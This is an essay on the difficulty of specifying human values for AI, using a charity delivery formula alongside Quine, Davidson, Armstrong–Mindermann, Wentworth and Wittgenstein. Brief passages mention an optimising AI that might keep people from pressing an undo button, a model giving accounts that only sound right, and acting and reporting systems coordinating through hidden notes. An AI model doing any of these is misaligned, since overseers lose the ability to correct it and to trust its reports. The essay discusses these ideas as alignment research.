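Donald Davidson, who built on Quine's work, pointed out in *Radical Interpretation* (1973) that what people say depends on both what their words mean and what they believe. If a man says what sounds like "it's raining" under a clear sky, he may be mistaken, or he may mean something else. An interpreter who knows neither his beliefs nor his meanings has to make an assumption about one to work out the other. Under Davidson's *principle of charity*, she assumes that his beliefs are consistent and that most of them are true, as far as she can judge. Davidson thought we could not understand anyone without this assumption, because if most of what a man said about rain came out false, there would be little reason to think he was talking about rain. In later work he extended the principle to what people want and value.

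Davidson accepted that more than one interpretation might remain. He compared the differences between them to the difference between Fahrenheit and Celsius, which assign different numbers to the same temperatures.

In a 1974 paper with the same title, David Lewis asked how the complete physical facts about a man called Karl, including those about his brain, determine what Karl believes, wants and means. Lewis proposed six constraints on an answer, and two of them matter most here. Under his version of charity, Karl believes and wants what he ought to, given the life he has led, and may also make the mistakes anybody with that life would make. Under his *rationalization principle*, Karl's beliefs and desires should give him good reasons for what he does. The other four concern Karl's language and how it fits his attitudes. Lewis doubted that two very different answers could satisfy all six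 constraints perfectly. If somebody found such a pair, he would conclude that philosophers had missed a constraint.

These accounts set different standards for a correct reading of someone's values, such as those of the volunteer who skips the poorest area because it came first last week. For Quine, a reading of her values is as correct as it can be once it fits everything she is disposed to do and say. Davidson would also require it to make her coherent and mostly right by the interpreter's standards. An engineer who believes that need should come first might therefore decide that she misread the poverty figures, because that seems more sensible to him than passing over the poorest area. Lewis would have him consider her life first. If she grew up in the last house on a delivery round, it makes sense that she cares about taking turns, and he should attribute that value to her even though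 he doesn't share it. On all three accounts, her own acknowledgement of a description is further evidence about her, not the test of whether the description is correct.

### When one more question settles it

An engineer who can't decide between two readings may simply have too little data. Suppose he has watched a volunteer make the first two choices below, and she chose the first-named area both times. He is considering two formulas.

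| Choice | Poverty − 2 × distance | Poverty − 5 × distance |
|---|---|---|
| 30% at 5 km, or 20% at 5 km | 20 against 10 | 5 against −5 |
| 20% at 3 km, or 20% at 6 km | 14 against 8 | 5 against −10 |
| 40% at 8 km, or 25% at 4 km | 24 against 17 | 0 against 5 |

Both formulas fit what she did. They had to, because in each of the first two choices the areas differ in only one respect, and any formula that counts poverty in an area's favour and distance against it would give the same answers. In the third choice, one area is 15 percentage points poorer but also 4 km further away. If *w* is the weight on distance, the further area wins when

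15 > 4*w*, so when *w* < 3.75.

Her answer therefore rules out one of the two formulas. Watching her real rounds might never have done so, since the town may not have two areas like these. Comparing Harbour and Hillside wouldn't have helped, because the van would go to Harbour first under either formula (22 against 20, and 19 against 5).

Some formulas differ in a way that no choice can reveal. Doubling every score gives 2 × poverty − 4 × distance, which ranks all areas in the same order as the charity's original formula. Armstrong and Mindermann (2017), in *Occam's razor is insufficient to infer the preferences of irrational agents*, do not consider this a problem, because the order of preference stays the same. It becomes a problem when the charity averages several people's scores, because someone whose scores are twice as large counts twice as much.

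The inference about 3.75 also assumes that the volunteer's choice reflects what she wants. If she picks the nearer area because it is late and she is tired, the engineer will conclude that her weight on distance is above 3.75, even though she would call the choice a lapse. To correct for this, he needs to know how her choices differ from what she wants, but he can learn this only from her choices.

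### When no further choice would help

Armstrong and Mindermann prove that an observer can't learn a person's values from her behaviour alone. They split any explanation of behaviour into two parts. The *reward* measures how good each action is by the person's own standards. The *planner* is whatever leads her from that reward to an action, including her biases and mistakes. The observer sees only the behaviour that the two produce together. The result holds even if he knows exactly what she would do in every situation.

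Three volunteers could make identical choices:

- Ana scores each area as poverty − 2 × distance and picks the highest. Hillside gets 20 and Harbour gets 22, so she picks Harbour.
- Bea's reward is 2 × distance − poverty, which means that she wants long trips to well-off areas. But she always picks the lowest score. Hillside gets −20 and Harbour gets −22, so she picks Harbour too, and defeats her own purpose every week.
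- Cleo wants nothing. Her planner is a list of what to do in each situation, and it happens to match what Ana does.

No real or hypothetical choice could distinguish them. The observer can't rule out any reward, because he can pair each one with a planner that, like Cleo's, ignores the reward and follows the list. Armstrong and Mindermann call the proof trivial.

The ambiguity matters more when a system acts on its reading. Suppose the software must send the van either to an area that scores 24 on Ana's formula or to one that scores 17. If it serves Ana, she loses nothing from the first choice and 7 points from the second. If it serves Bea, the scores are −24 and −17, so she loses 7 points from the first choice and nothing from the second. The two expected losses add up to 7 whatever the software does, even if it tosses a coin, so at least one of them must be 3.5 or more. Armstrong and Mindermann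 cite a general theorem by Tom Everitt and colleagues, which shows that whatever policy a machine follows, there is some possible reward on which it falls short of the best result by at least half of the largest possible shortfall.

The result differs from Quine's thesis in that there may well be a fact about whether the charity has an Ana or a Bea, and that fact may be in her head. Lewis let his interpreter use what is in Karl's head, so a theorem about outward behaviour doesn't refute him. The theorem does apply to engineers who have only records of people's choices.

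### Simplicity and charity as tie-breakers

Preferring the simplest explanation does not reliably rule out absurd ones like Bea and Cleo. Armstrong and Mindermann use a standard mathematical version of Occam's razor, which measures an explanation's complexity by the length of the shortest computer program that produces it. "Poverty minus twice the distance, take the highest" is no shorter than "twice the distance minus poverty, take the lowest". More generally, reversing both the reward and the planner turns any explanation into its opposite and adds very little to the program.

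Preferring simpler explanations doesn't rule out Cleo either. A program that fully explains someone's behaviour already contains what it needs to calculate her choices. With a few more lines, it can output those choices together with a reward of zero. So the explanation on which she wants nothing is at most slightly longer than the shortest explanation.

Armstrong and Mindermann suspect that the razor would even favour Cleo's account over the true one. A realistic account of a person has to state how strong each of her biases is and when it operates. In one experiment, irrelevant digits from people's social security numbers changed what they would pay for goods, and the effect seemed to be stronger for chocolate than for wine. An account with all this detail should be much longer than Cleo's. This is a conjecture, supported only by informal arguments, and the tie between Ana and Bea doesn't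 depend on it.

Program lengths also depend on the programming language. Somebody could design a language in which the sensible reading takes a single character, but she would already have to know which reading was sensible.

Charity works better against these two. Lewis's rationalization principle rules out Bea, whose wants never give her a good reason for what she does, and Cleo, who has no wants. But Armstrong and Mindermann describe another reading that easily satisfies the principle. It assigns a reward of 1 to whatever the person actually does and 0 to everything else, so she is perfectly rational, always gets what she wants and never makes a mistake. On this reading, the volunteer who passed over areas with many recent immigrants wanted to pass them over, and she also wanted to express dismay when the engineer showed her the pattern.

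To allow for a person's mistakes, an interpreter needs a view about which wants it would make sense for that person to have. Lewis's version of charity requires such a view, but the interpreter can't get it from observation alone. Armstrong and Mindermann call premises of this kind *normative assumptions*. They infer that people must share some of them, because people often agree about when someone else is being irrational.

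The paper collects evidence that this agreement has limits. Joan Miller found in 1984 that Americans and Indians explained the same behaviour in systematically different ways. Paul Slovic and Amos Tversky found in 1974 that people disagreed about the rational choice in a well-known puzzle about gambles, and that some changed their minds after hearing an argument. So the engineer can use charity to rule out Bea, whom nobody found plausible anyway. Charity helps much less in deciding whether a volunteer puts the neediest first or believes in taking turns, since a sensible person could do either.

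### What language models read into choices

A language model that predicts a person's choices also favours some explanations over others because of its training. In *Deep Value Benchmark*, Ashkinaze, Shen and colleagues (2025) examined whether models shown a person's choices base their predictions on the value behind those choices or on a superficial feature that happens to accompany it.

In one of their examples, an imaginary user chooses between AI assistants for legal work. She always picks an assistant that takes care to avoid harm and sends frequent updates over one that corrects past errors and reports only when necessary. The model then has to predict her choice between two new assistants, one that avoids harm but seldom reports and one that corrects errors and reports often. If it picks the first, it has based its prediction on the value of avoiding harm rather than on the frequency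 of updates, and if it picks the second, the reverse is true.

The researchers built 400 such combinations from eleven values, including justice, honesty and respect for tradition, and twenty pairs of superficial features, such as formal and informal address. They tested nine models, giving each one 5, 20 or 40 examples before a question. Random guessing would match the value half the time. The models' choices matched it in 30% of cases on average, ranging from 23% for GPT-4.1 mini to 40% for Gemini 2.0 Flash. Extra examples made almost no difference, and larger models did slightly worse than smaller ones. In a follow-up, telling the models to go by the deeper value raised the average only to 33%, while having them reason step by step lowered it to 25%.

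The score measures whether the models favour the value or the feature as the explanation for a user's choices when the evidence supports both equally, so the 70% is not an error rate. In the examples, the value and the feature always occur together, so a user who cared only about updates would have made the same choices. Ashkinaze and colleagues created this shortage of data on purpose, and a single example with the features swapped would have separated the two explanations. They accept that going by the value isn't always the reasonable prediction.

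The human checks don't provide a baseline for that score. In one, people were told which value a user preferred and predicted her choice as the researchers intended in 91% of 200 trials. In another, they were told which combinations of value and feature the two options represented, and matched them correctly in 98% of 210 trials. This is good evidence that the written options expressed what the researchers intended. But in both checks the value and its feature still appeared together, and people didn't have to infer the value from earlier choices. The study therefore doesn't show how often a person would have relied on the updates.

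The researchers also gave these checks to language models, which did well on them. The models could therefore recognise a named value in an option, but they rarely followed that value when they had only the user's choices to learn it from. The nine models date from 2024 and 2025, and newer ones may do better.

### Asking instead of watching

The philosopher Travis LaCroix thinks that naming the value is necessary. In *The Linguistic Dead Zone of Value-Aligned Agency, Natural and Artificial* (2024), he argues that robust value alignment requires linguistic communication. He treats alignment as what economists call a *principal-agent problem*, in which one party (the principal) delegates a task to another (the agent). For example, a homeowner who wants the best price hires an estate agent who would prefer a quick sale.

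LaCroix thinks the trouble between the homeowner and the estate agent lies in what they don't know, rather than in their wanting different things. In a standard economic model, a homeowner who knew everything the agent knows and does could write a contract that made him act exactly as she wished. Two people who want the same thing can also fail for lack of information. If one picks a number and both win a prize when the other guesses it, they will usually lose. LaCroix concludes that alignment is mainly a problem of communicating information. More complex information needs a richer channel, and language is uniquely rich because it can combine familiar words into endlessly many new sentences, so complex alignment needs language.

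The contract works because the estate agent wants his commission and the homeowner can withhold it. An engineer may know exactly what a program will do and still not know how to make it do something better. LaCroix acknowledges that the economic model is an idealisation, but his conclusion that missing information is the main problem relies heavily on that model.

The step from "uniquely rich" to "necessary" is also doubtful. In an earlier draft, *The Linguistic Blind Spot of Value-Aligned Agency, Natural and Artificial* (2022), LaCroix sets out the argument in seven steps and calls the premise about the uniqueness of language perhaps the most contentious. One objection is that a future machine might read people's values directly from their brains. LaCroix replies in the draft that thought may itself take place in a mental language, in which case the machine would still be receiving linguistic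 information. Many philosophers and psychologists reject the theory of a mental language. Even if it is true, a machine that scans someone's brain is not communicating with her in any ordinary sense.

It is also unclear who has to use language. The charity's software doesn't understand language, yet it would serve the volunteers well if they and the engineer talked to each other properly. LaCroix allows that simple signals are enough to align simple values, so he could say that one van is too simple a case to count. But he deliberately leaves "robust" vague in the draft, and without a threshold it is hard to say what would refute the claim. He doubts that present language models use language meaningfully. He says that if a later model did understand language and alignment improved, that would further support his claim.

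LaCroix also makes the weaker claim that language is highly valuable for alignment, which is easy to accept. He points out that asking people what they prefer is much faster than watching them until a pattern appears, and when the stakes are high there may be no time to watch. Asking can also reveal that a formula lacks a term. When a volunteer says "they came first last week", the engineer learns that he needs a term for turns. The Deep Value Benchmark is also consistent with LaCroix's weaker claim, since the models did much better once they had the value in words.

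But speech is also behaviour, so Armstrong and Mindermann's result applies to it as well. Bea might tell the engineer that she wants the food to reach the poorest when she wants the opposite, because her planner reverses her speech along with everything else. He can take a volunteer at her word only if he assumes that people generally mean what they say and that he understands their words as they do. The first assumption is usually safe, but the charity got its formula because he relied on the second when the volunteers sincerely told him that deliveries should be "fair".

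## Where specifying values differs from translating a text

The engineer's job at the charity looks much like a translator's. The volunteers gave him a word, and he wrote it as algebra that missed what some of them meant. The AI researcher John Wentworth argues in *Alignment as Translation*, a 2020 post, that translation is the central problem in getting AI to do what people want.

### A first sentence without a dictionary

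Wentworth imagines software with a perfect molecule-level model of the physical world. It can predict the pressure waves in the air when somebody says "cat", but nothing in the model connects those waves with the organs and cells that make up a cat. People want healthy cats and fair deliveries, but the model has no such terms, so someone has to describe what people want in terms the model does have.

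He compares the ways of doing this to ways of translating English into Korean. Programmers translate by hand, and better programming languages would help them as a dictionary helps a translator. Training a system on examples is like pointing at trees and saying "tree" to Korean speakers who don't know they are in a language lesson. Training by reward is like paying them whenever they happen to translate something correctly, which works only if somebody can recognise a correct translation. The obvious solution, having the machine learn the language and do the rest itself, requires somebody to first get across something like "please learn this language". The machine can't help with that sentence, because nobody has yet conveyed to it that they want a translation.

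One reader objected that a capable system would probably have concepts of trees and people as well as molecules. Wentworth replied that this helps only to the extent that the system's concepts resemble human ones.

Paul Christiano, another AI researcher, described a related problem in 2020. Suppose a model has read vast amounts of English and of Klingon, a stand-in for any alien language, and writes both fluently. No text exists in both languages, and nobody speaks both. The model has presumably learned enough to translate, but nobody can train it to translate well, because nobody can tell a good translation from one that is merely plausible. If asked to complete the sentence "the researchers concluded that this phrase means", it would at best predict what researchers would conclude, including their mistakes. Similarly, a model might have learned exactly what the volunteers mean by "fair"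 and still give them an account that only sounds right.

### Values about things nobody sees

In *The Pointers Problem*, Wentworth argues that the human values to be translated concern things in people's own picture of the world, most of which they infer rather than observe. Statisticians call such inferred quantities *latent variables*. For example, a volunteer wants children in Hillside to have enough to eat, including children she will never meet, and merely believing that they do would not satisfy her.

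A system that learns from people's reactions can miss this. In one of Wentworth's examples, an AI shows a man pictures from possible worlds and asks him to rank them. He ranks the worlds with mass graves on the news lowest, but he can't lower a world's rank for killings that the pictures leave out, so the AI concludes that he wants massacres to stay out of the news.

People can also value things that don't exist. Someone might care about the happiness of ghosts, but a correct model of the world has no ghosts in it. The charity could face a milder version of this problem if a volunteer wanted food to go to "the fishing families of Harbour" and the last boat had left in 1990. The engineer couldn't use a dictionary to find out whether the volunteer would now want the food to go to those families' grandchildren or to whoever lives in Harbour.

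Where two models do describe the same reality, a mathematician can try to construct the dictionary. *Ontological Crises in Artificial Agents' Value Systems* (2011) proposes a map from each state in a new model to the states of the old model that it might correspond to, with a probability for each. Suppose that in the volunteer's picture a household is either in need, so that helping it is worth 1, or not in need, so that helping it is worth 0. The software's model has incomes and savings instead. If the map sends a household with a low income and some savings to "in need" with probability 0.7, then helping it is worth

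0.7 × 1 + 0.3 × 0 = 0.7.

The map depends only on the structure of the two models, so nobody asks the volunteer whether she had such a household in mind.

Wentworth and Lorell (2025), in *Natural Latents*, prove when such a translation is guaranteed to exist. Alice and Bob make the same predictions about some observations but may explain them with different concepts. Alice can be certain that Bob's concepts determine one of hers if it meets two conditions. First, once she knows the concept's value, one observation gives her no further information about another. Second, she can work out that value from any single observation. The temperature of a gas at equilibrium meets both conditions. She can measure it from any large chunk of the gas, and once she knows it, she can learn nothing more about one chunk by examining another. No other kind of concept has this guarantee, because Bob might explain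 everything using just one of the observations, and Alice's concept would then have to be recoverable from that observation.

Wentworth and Lorell also think that concepts converge in practice. Babies learn words from a handful of examples, and neural networks appear to contain representations of human concepts. That is encouraging for "tree" and perhaps for "poor", but less so for "fair". If some volunteers use "fair" to mean according to need and others use it to mean taking turns, nobody can work out what the group means from one volunteer's judgements. A translation might still exist, but it would not be guaranteed.

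### Trial, error and rare cases

Rohin Shah, who wrote the *Alignment Newsletter*, a digest of AI safety research, liked the comparison but doubted that translation was the central problem. In the discussion below *Alignment as Translation*, he pointed out that it leaves out whether the AI is optimising for something. If mistranslation were the only danger, people would see the AI start doing something strange and turn it off, so he would work on an undo button and on making the system act slowly. Optimisation threatens this plan because an AI that pursues a goal might deliberately keep people from pressing the button.

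Wentworth agreed that optimisation is enough to make an AI dangerous but argued that an AI can be dangerous without it. A confusing control panel in a missile silo is dangerous even though the missiles have no goals. Software that can make large, fast and irreversible changes needs a correct translation too. He added that "reversible" is itself a human notion that somebody would have to translate.

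Shah thought that acting slowly and reversibly would remove about 95% of the problems. People could start with tasks they can check quickly and use the resulting system to help design a better one, repeating this until little risk remained. Wentworth answered that a dictionary that is 95% accurate can't correct itself. Someone might use it to ask a Korean friend for help and mix up "what would you say to convey this?" with "what should I say to convey this?" The answers to these two questions are nearly always the same but occasionally differ.

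Shah's reply was that the missing information comes from trying things and seeing whether the system did what people wanted. Trials do supply new information, but Wentworth expected most of the value and most of the risk to lie in rare cases, which trials seldom include. Suppose the charity's formula goes badly wrong only when a certain road closes, which happens on one round in 500. The chance of discovering this in two years of weekly rounds is

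1 − 0.998¹⁰⁴ ≈ 19%.

Shah conceded that repeated correction might stall in this way. He had an intuition that it wouldn't, but no good argument for it. He later called the point about rare cases somewhat persuasive, but maintained that in some fields testing can reduce failures to an acceptable level.

The harm from a single failure matters more here than either man's intuition. Shah's method suits the charity well because it can apologise to a household and send the van the next day. A hospital that learns from its mistakes which patients needed care learns too late for some of them. A trial also yields information about a value only if someone who knows what the word was supposed to mean sees the result and complains.

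### An unfinished text with many authors

A translator of the *Odyssey* can go back to the Greek whenever she is unsure, but the engineer can only go back to the volunteers, who said "fair" without having considered closed roads. When he asks one of them what would be fair if a road closed, she may be making up her mind on the spot, so he has no earlier meaning to check her answer against. LaCroix argues that alignment takes more than translating the best moral theories into a programming language, even though those theories might seem more like finished texts. A translator can also leave an ambiguous passage ambiguous, and many consider that a duty, but the engineer's formula has to send the van somewhere even when "fair" is ambiguous.

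Translation theorists can answer part of this, because many of them no longer treat the source text as the final authority. In 1984, Katharina Reiss and Hans Vermeer set out *skopos theory* (from the Greek for "purpose"), which judges a translation by how well it serves the purpose for which it was made. Translators also write to living authors, who sometimes change their minds. On this view, the engineer's call about the road is ordinary professional practice. But he would still need to know the purpose, and the volunteers may disagree about that too.

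Translators also work with texts by many authors, such as the Bible, but they translate all four gospels and leave the reader to deal with the differences. In the second century Tatian merged the four into a single story, but the churches that used it eventually returned to the separate gospels. The charity can't keep its volunteers' differing views separate in this way, because it has only one van.

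Publishing a specification can also change the values it describes, whereas a new English *Odyssey* leaves the Greek as it was. If the charity pins the scores to the wall, volunteers may begin to call a round fair because it follows the scores, a danger that philosophers call value capture. The formula would then match their use of "fair", even though it was never a good translation of what they had meant by the word before.

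This has literary precedents too. Milan Kundera revised the French translations of his Czech novels and declared them as authentic as the originals. But Kundera had both texts in front of him and made that decision himself, whereas the volunteers might change what they mean without noticing.

### Nobody to ask

Publishers can usually find someone who reads both languages to judge a translation. The charity can almost do the same, since its engineer understands both English and algebra, as does any volunteer who remembers school mathematics. But nobody can check a learned preference model this way, because nobody can read its fitted numbers as a statement about fairness.

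*Mesatranslation and Metatranslation*, a 2022 post, distinguishes between translating human goals into a model of the world cruder than people's own and translating between people and a richer model. It predicts that progress in AI will mostly solve the first problem but considers the second much harder. It challenges anyone who thinks the second kind of translation must be possible to explain how to put a rat's model of the world into human terms. The example shows that the task may be hard, but a language model differs from a rat in that people can talk to it.

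When two peoples first meet, some of them become bilingual by living and trading together. *AI alignment as a translation problem* recommends something similar for people and AI systems. The two sides would exchange information, test whether both regard a plan as beneficial, act on it cautiously, and then talk again. According to the post, people would do more of the learning, because AI systems will observe much that people don't.

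A reader of Wentworth's post pointed out that programs can also learn to translate between two languages without any matched sentences. Researchers could trust this result because speakers of the languages could check the translations, but Christiano's puzzle rules out such a check.

### When the reader optimises

Someone who reads an awkward phrase in a translated novel usually guesses what the author meant. But software that maximises a score picks whatever scores highest, including options that score well only because of errors in the score. The British economist Charles Goodhart observed in 1975 that a statistical regularity tends to collapse once people rely on it for control. The more familiar wording of *Goodhart's law*, that a measure stops being a good measure when it becomes a target, came later.

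*Rethinking Reward Model Evaluation* (2024) describes the most basic form of the effect, in which the proxy equals the true value plus independent noise. Suppose that possible rounds differ in how fair they really are, with a standard deviation of 10 points, and that the score adds an unrelated error, also with a standard deviation of 10. If both follow the usual bell curve, a round that scores *s* points above average has an expected true value of

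*s* × 10²/(10² + 10²) = *s*/2 above average.

So half of the apparent advantage is error, and that half grows as the software searches through more rounds for the best score.

| Rounds compared | Winner's score above average | Its true value above average | Overstatement |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 22 | 11 | 11 |
| 100 | 35 | 18 | 18 |
| 10,000 | 54 | 27 | 27 |

More searching gives the charity fairer rounds here, though its estimate of their fairness becomes less accurate. Other errors do more harm. Suppose the software maximises the number of stops, *n*, but a round is worth *n* × (12 − *n*/5) to the households, because each added stop shortens every visit. Twenty stops are worth 160 and thirty are worth 180. At sixty stops, the visits are so short that the round is worth nothing, although the software gives it the highest score of the three.

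Karwowski and colleagues (2023), in *Goodhart's Law in Reinforcement Learning*, found this rise and fall in a wide range of simulated environments. They also give an early-stopping rule that provably avoids the fall. In one experiment in *Rethinking Reward Model Evaluation*, optimising for almost any of the proxies noticeably lowered the true score. Independent noise of the kind in the table would not explain this. *Mesatranslation and Metatranslation* compares the difference to that between an engineering fault and an attack, since ordinary faults turn up at random but a strong optimiser searches out the places where the goal is badly written.

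Some readers of translations do this too. In 1840 Māori chiefs and representatives of the British Crown signed the Treaty of Waitangi. In the English text the chiefs gave up sovereignty, but the Māori text, which most of them signed, used *kāwanatanga*, a word closer to "governance". The two sides went on to claim very different things under the treaty, and New Zealanders still argue about it. One reader of Wentworth's post made a similar point about law, saying that even if a machine understood people as well as they understand each other, people would still have all the trouble of interpreting a constitution under hostile pressure for 300 years.

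The reply shows that optimisation isn't limited to software. But translators who expect hostile readers write differently from translators of novels, and a lawyer might compare a dozen readings of a clause, while a program quickly compares ten thousand.

### Wording, effect and purpose

In 1964, Eugene Nida, who worked on Bible translation, distinguished two aims a translator can have. *Formal equivalence* preserves the form and structure of the original. *Dynamic equivalence* tries to produce a response in new readers similar to that of the original readers. Nida admired J. B. Phillips's rendering of the line where Paul tells the Romans to greet one another with a holy kiss, which has them shake hands heartily instead.

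An engineer who aimed at equivalence of wording would use only terms that matched something the volunteers had said, so he would have to drop distance, which nobody mentioned. If he aimed at equivalence of effect, he would ask whether people responded to the van's rounds as they respond to a round they call fair. The second aim is closer to what endorsement requires, but it is unclear whose response counts, since the software that receives the formula has no response. Mary Snell-Hornby criticized equivalence more broadly, arguing that the idea is imprecise and wrongly suggests that languages are symmetrical.

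Skopos theorists begin with a *translation brief*, which states the translation's purpose, readers and conditions of use. Kayano and Sugawara (2025), in *Specification-Aware Machine Translation and Evaluation for Purpose Alignment*, tested the idea on texts for investors from 33 listed Japanese companies. They compared five English versions: the company's official translation, the output of a conventional translation program, a language model's revision of that output, and translations by a language model with and without a brief. Experts looked for errors and users ranked the versions, and both groups preferred the translation made with a brief, even over the official one. An automatic quality measure scored the conventional program's output highest, which shows that a convenient measure can differ widely from the judgement of the people it stands in for. The result doesn't show that the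 official translators did their job badly, because they may have worked to other instructions.

A brief would have helped the charity. If the volunteers had written down that the score must settle the order of visits and that the households must be able to accept it, the engineer would have known that he couldn't choose the meaning of "fair" alone. But a brief normally comes from the client, whose purpose may differ from the reader's. Christiane Nord, who developed skopos theory further, therefore added a duty of loyalty to everyone involved, including the original author. This duty would oblige the engineer to consider the households, even though only the volunteers are his clients.

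### Translating back

In *back-translation*, one person translates a text, a second person who hasn't seen the original translates the result back, and someone compares the back-translation with the original. Researchers use it to check questionnaires. The charity could do the same by having a colleague who missed the meeting describe the formula in English. The volunteers would then compare her description with what they had asked for.

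Wentworth suggests a version for training, in which one group translates into Korean, another translates back, and both earn a reward when the result matches the original. A reader of his post pointed out that the system that acts might write the instructions down somewhere, and the system that reports might read them out. In the same way, the charity's engineer could put "makes deliveries fair" in a comment at the top of his code, and his colleague could copy it into her description.

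Even an honest back-translation can fail, because two different formulas can have the same description. Suppose the charity also serves Moorside, the poorest and most distant area, and the engineer is choosing between subtracting distance and dividing by it.

| Area | Poverty rate (%) | Distance (km) | Poverty − 2 × distance | Poverty ÷ distance |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Moorside | 45 | 10 | 25 | 4.5 |
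| Harbour | 24 | 1 | 22 | 24 |
| Hillside | 30 | 5 | 20 | 6 |

His colleague could accurately describe either formula by writing "poorer areas score higher, and areas further away score lower." The volunteers might well agree that this is what they want. Yet Moorside gets delivery first under one formula and last under the other. Comparing Harbour with Hillside would not show them the difference, since Harbour ranks above Hillside under both.

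The colleague could add that each kilometre subtracts two points, which would distinguish the formulas. But the more exact her description is, the more it resembles the formula written out in words, and the volunteers may have trouble following it. She could instead attach the order of visits that the formula produces. That would expose the problem here if she included an area like Moorside, where the formulas disagree.

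Human translators face a version of this problem. Richard Brislin, who did much to establish back-translation in psychology, warned in 1970 that a skilled back-translator can make sense of a poor translation and so hide its faults. Professionals therefore combine back-translation with other checks. Bible translators read drafts to speakers of the language who had no part in the work and ask them to retell the passage. These listeners can say whether the text is clear and natural, but few can judge whether it matches the Greek, so a consultant checks that.

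At the charity, the volunteers know what the original word meant but have trouble reading the formula. The households live with the result, though they neither chose the word nor wrote the formula. A household in Moorside could still report what was wrong with dividing by distance, because the van would come to them last every week.

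## Acknowledgement as the test of a correct description

One of the volunteers may read a back-translation of the formula and say "yes, that is what I meant". Quine, Davidson and Lewis would treat her answer as one more piece of evidence about her. Ludwig Wittgenstein thought that some descriptions of a person can't be correct unless that person acknowledges them.

### The remark in the Big Typescript

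On page 410 of the Big Typescript, a working draft of 1932–33 (*Wittgenstein Nachlass TS 213*), Wittgenstein gives philosophers the task of expressing a mistaken train of thought so accurately that the person who had it says, "Yes, that's exactly the way I meant it". Muench (1993), in *The Analogy Between Psychoanalysis and Wittgenstein's Later Philosophical Methods*, translates the key sentence as "For only if he acknowledges it as such, is it the correct expression." Wittgenstein follows this sentence with the word "Psychoanalysis" in brackets.

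Wittgenstein's German, which Majetschak quotes in part in *Psychoanalyse der grammatischen Mißdeutungen*, uses *nur wenn* ("only if"), so it makes acknowledgement a necessary condition without saying it is sufficient. Wittgenstein is also writing about the expression of a feeling (*Gefühl*) and the source of a thought, so applying the remark to values needs a further argument. He typed two versions of the condition side by side. In one, the person acknowledges that the words really are the expression of his feeling, which sounds like confirming a fact. In the other, he acknowledges them as the correct expression, which sounds more like giving approval.

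In Freud's therapy, the analyst suggests what lies behind a patient's symptom, and the patient has to recognise it. Wittgenstein treated philosophical puzzlement in a similar way. Majetschak gives the example of someone who worries about what kind of hidden process knowing could be. Perhaps he has assumed that "know" and "think" name activities inside him, as "run" and "build" name activities that anyone can see. The diagnosis is correct only if he can say that he had been picturing knowing this way.

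Around 1932 Wittgenstein tried the method on Martin Heidegger's phrase "the nothing nothings". He guessed that Heidegger pictured being as an island in an endless sea of nothing, which dissolves whatever falls into it. According to Majetschak, Wittgenstein thought one couldn't show that this was the right picture, since Heidegger could simply have said no.

Wittgenstein kept comparing his method with psychoanalysis until 1938 but left the comparison out of the final version of *Philosophical Investigations*, his main later book.

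### Reasons and causes

The remark fits a distinction Wittgenstein drew in his lectures of the early 1930s. People find a cause by experiment, but finding someone's reason requires her agreement. Ben-Moshe explains in *On Wittgenstein's Notion of a Surveyable Representation* that one conjectures a cause and tests it, whereas a person can know her own reason first-hand.

One of the charity's volunteers ends most of her rounds near her own house. If the engineer suspects that tiredness is the cause, he can compare her morning rounds with her evening ones and draw a conclusion without her agreement. Another volunteer skips the poorest area and gives the reason "they came first last week". He could study a hundred of her rounds without finding that reason, because several others might fit them equally well.

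A volunteer who acknowledges a reason as her own is *avowing* it, which differs from reporting on herself. *on 'what makes correct' an interpretation* (2015), a blog post about psychoanalysis, illustrates avowal with a man called Geoffrey. When he says "I feel guilty" and means it, he is speaking from his guilt, not announcing a conclusion about himself. If the volunteer looks at her data and says "I seem to pass over areas with many immigrants", she is only reporting, and she could say the same of a stranger. A specification of her values has to state what she would avow.

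Davidson argued in 1963 that a person's reason for acting must also be a cause of what she does. A volunteer may have two good reasons to skip Moorside, that it came first last week and that the hill is hard on the van, yet act on only one. Which one she acted on looks like a causal question, and she could get it wrong. This is a serious objection to Wittgenstein's account of explaining actions. It matters less here because the engineer mainly needs to know which considerations she stands by, and she can tell him that even if she is mistaken about which one she acted on last Tuesday.

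### Knowing and acknowledging

The American philosopher Stanley Cavell used "acknowledge" in a different sense. In "Knowing and Acknowledging" (1969), he answered sceptics who doubt that anyone can know that another person is in pain. He argued that a person's pain makes a claim on others, who must do or show something in response as well as know about it. He pointed out that someone can know that he is late without acknowledging it. If he didn't know, he would merely be ignorant, but if he knows and doesn't acknowledge it, he may be treating the people who waited with indifference or coldness.

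When an engineer writes a specification of a stakeholder's values, the stakeholder may acknowledge the description as hers, and the engineer may acknowledge that she has a claim on him.

Either can happen without the other. Suppose a Hillside household complains that always coming last is unfair. The engineer writes the complaint down and reads it back, and the household says "yes, exactly", but he then files it and leaves the formula unchanged. The household has acknowledged his description without being acknowledged by him. He might also respond generously to a complaint he has misunderstood, for instance by sending Hillside bigger boxes.

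Acknowledging a claim doesn't commit him to granting it, since with one van, some area has to come last. But he owes the people in that area an explanation, and telling them "the score was 20" explains little.

### What putting a value into words does to it

Klingefjord and colleagues used Charles Taylor's account of values for the cards on which they recorded people's values. In "What Is Human Agency?" (1977), Taylor argued that putting what one cares about into words partly shapes it, whereas calling a table brown leaves the table unchanged. This is a reason to think that the stakeholder's own view of the description matters.

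One of Taylor's examples is a man who is struggling with his weight and sees the struggle as a matter of dignity. Someone persuades him that it is only a question of trading one pleasure against others. His struggle then changes, because giving in no longer degrades him and only means losing some other satisfaction. Taylor still held that some of the accounts people give of themselves are more truthful than others, and that people can delude themselves.

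On this view, a volunteer who says for the first time that areas should take turns may be making a vague concern definite. Syrigos, in *Wittgenstein on Freud's Interpretation of Dreams*, asks a similar question about dreams, whether the meaning a patient reaches with the analyst belongs to the original dream or the interpretation has changed the dream. The engineer can accept some uncertainty about this because the formula is for next week's rounds and he needs to know what she values now, but if he supplied the words, he helped shape the value he is recording.

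### The argument in three steps

Together these ideas suggest an argument:

1. What a person values depends partly on how she understands it.
2. A description of something that depends on her understanding in this way is not correct if she understands the description and rejects it.
3. So a specification describes her values only if she acknowledges it once she is informed.

The third line goes further than the first two allow. Write *C* for "the description is correct", *U* for "she understands it" and *R* for "she rejects it". The second premise is

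(*U* and *R*) → not *C*, which is equivalent to *C* → not (*U* and *R*).

Nobody who understands a correct description of her values rejects it. But a volunteer may not have rejected a specification simply because she has never seen the formula, or because she has studied it and can't make up her mind. It follows only that she *would* acknowledge a correct specification if she understood it and reached a settled view. The obvious way to find out whether she would is to ask her, since the alternative is to guess.

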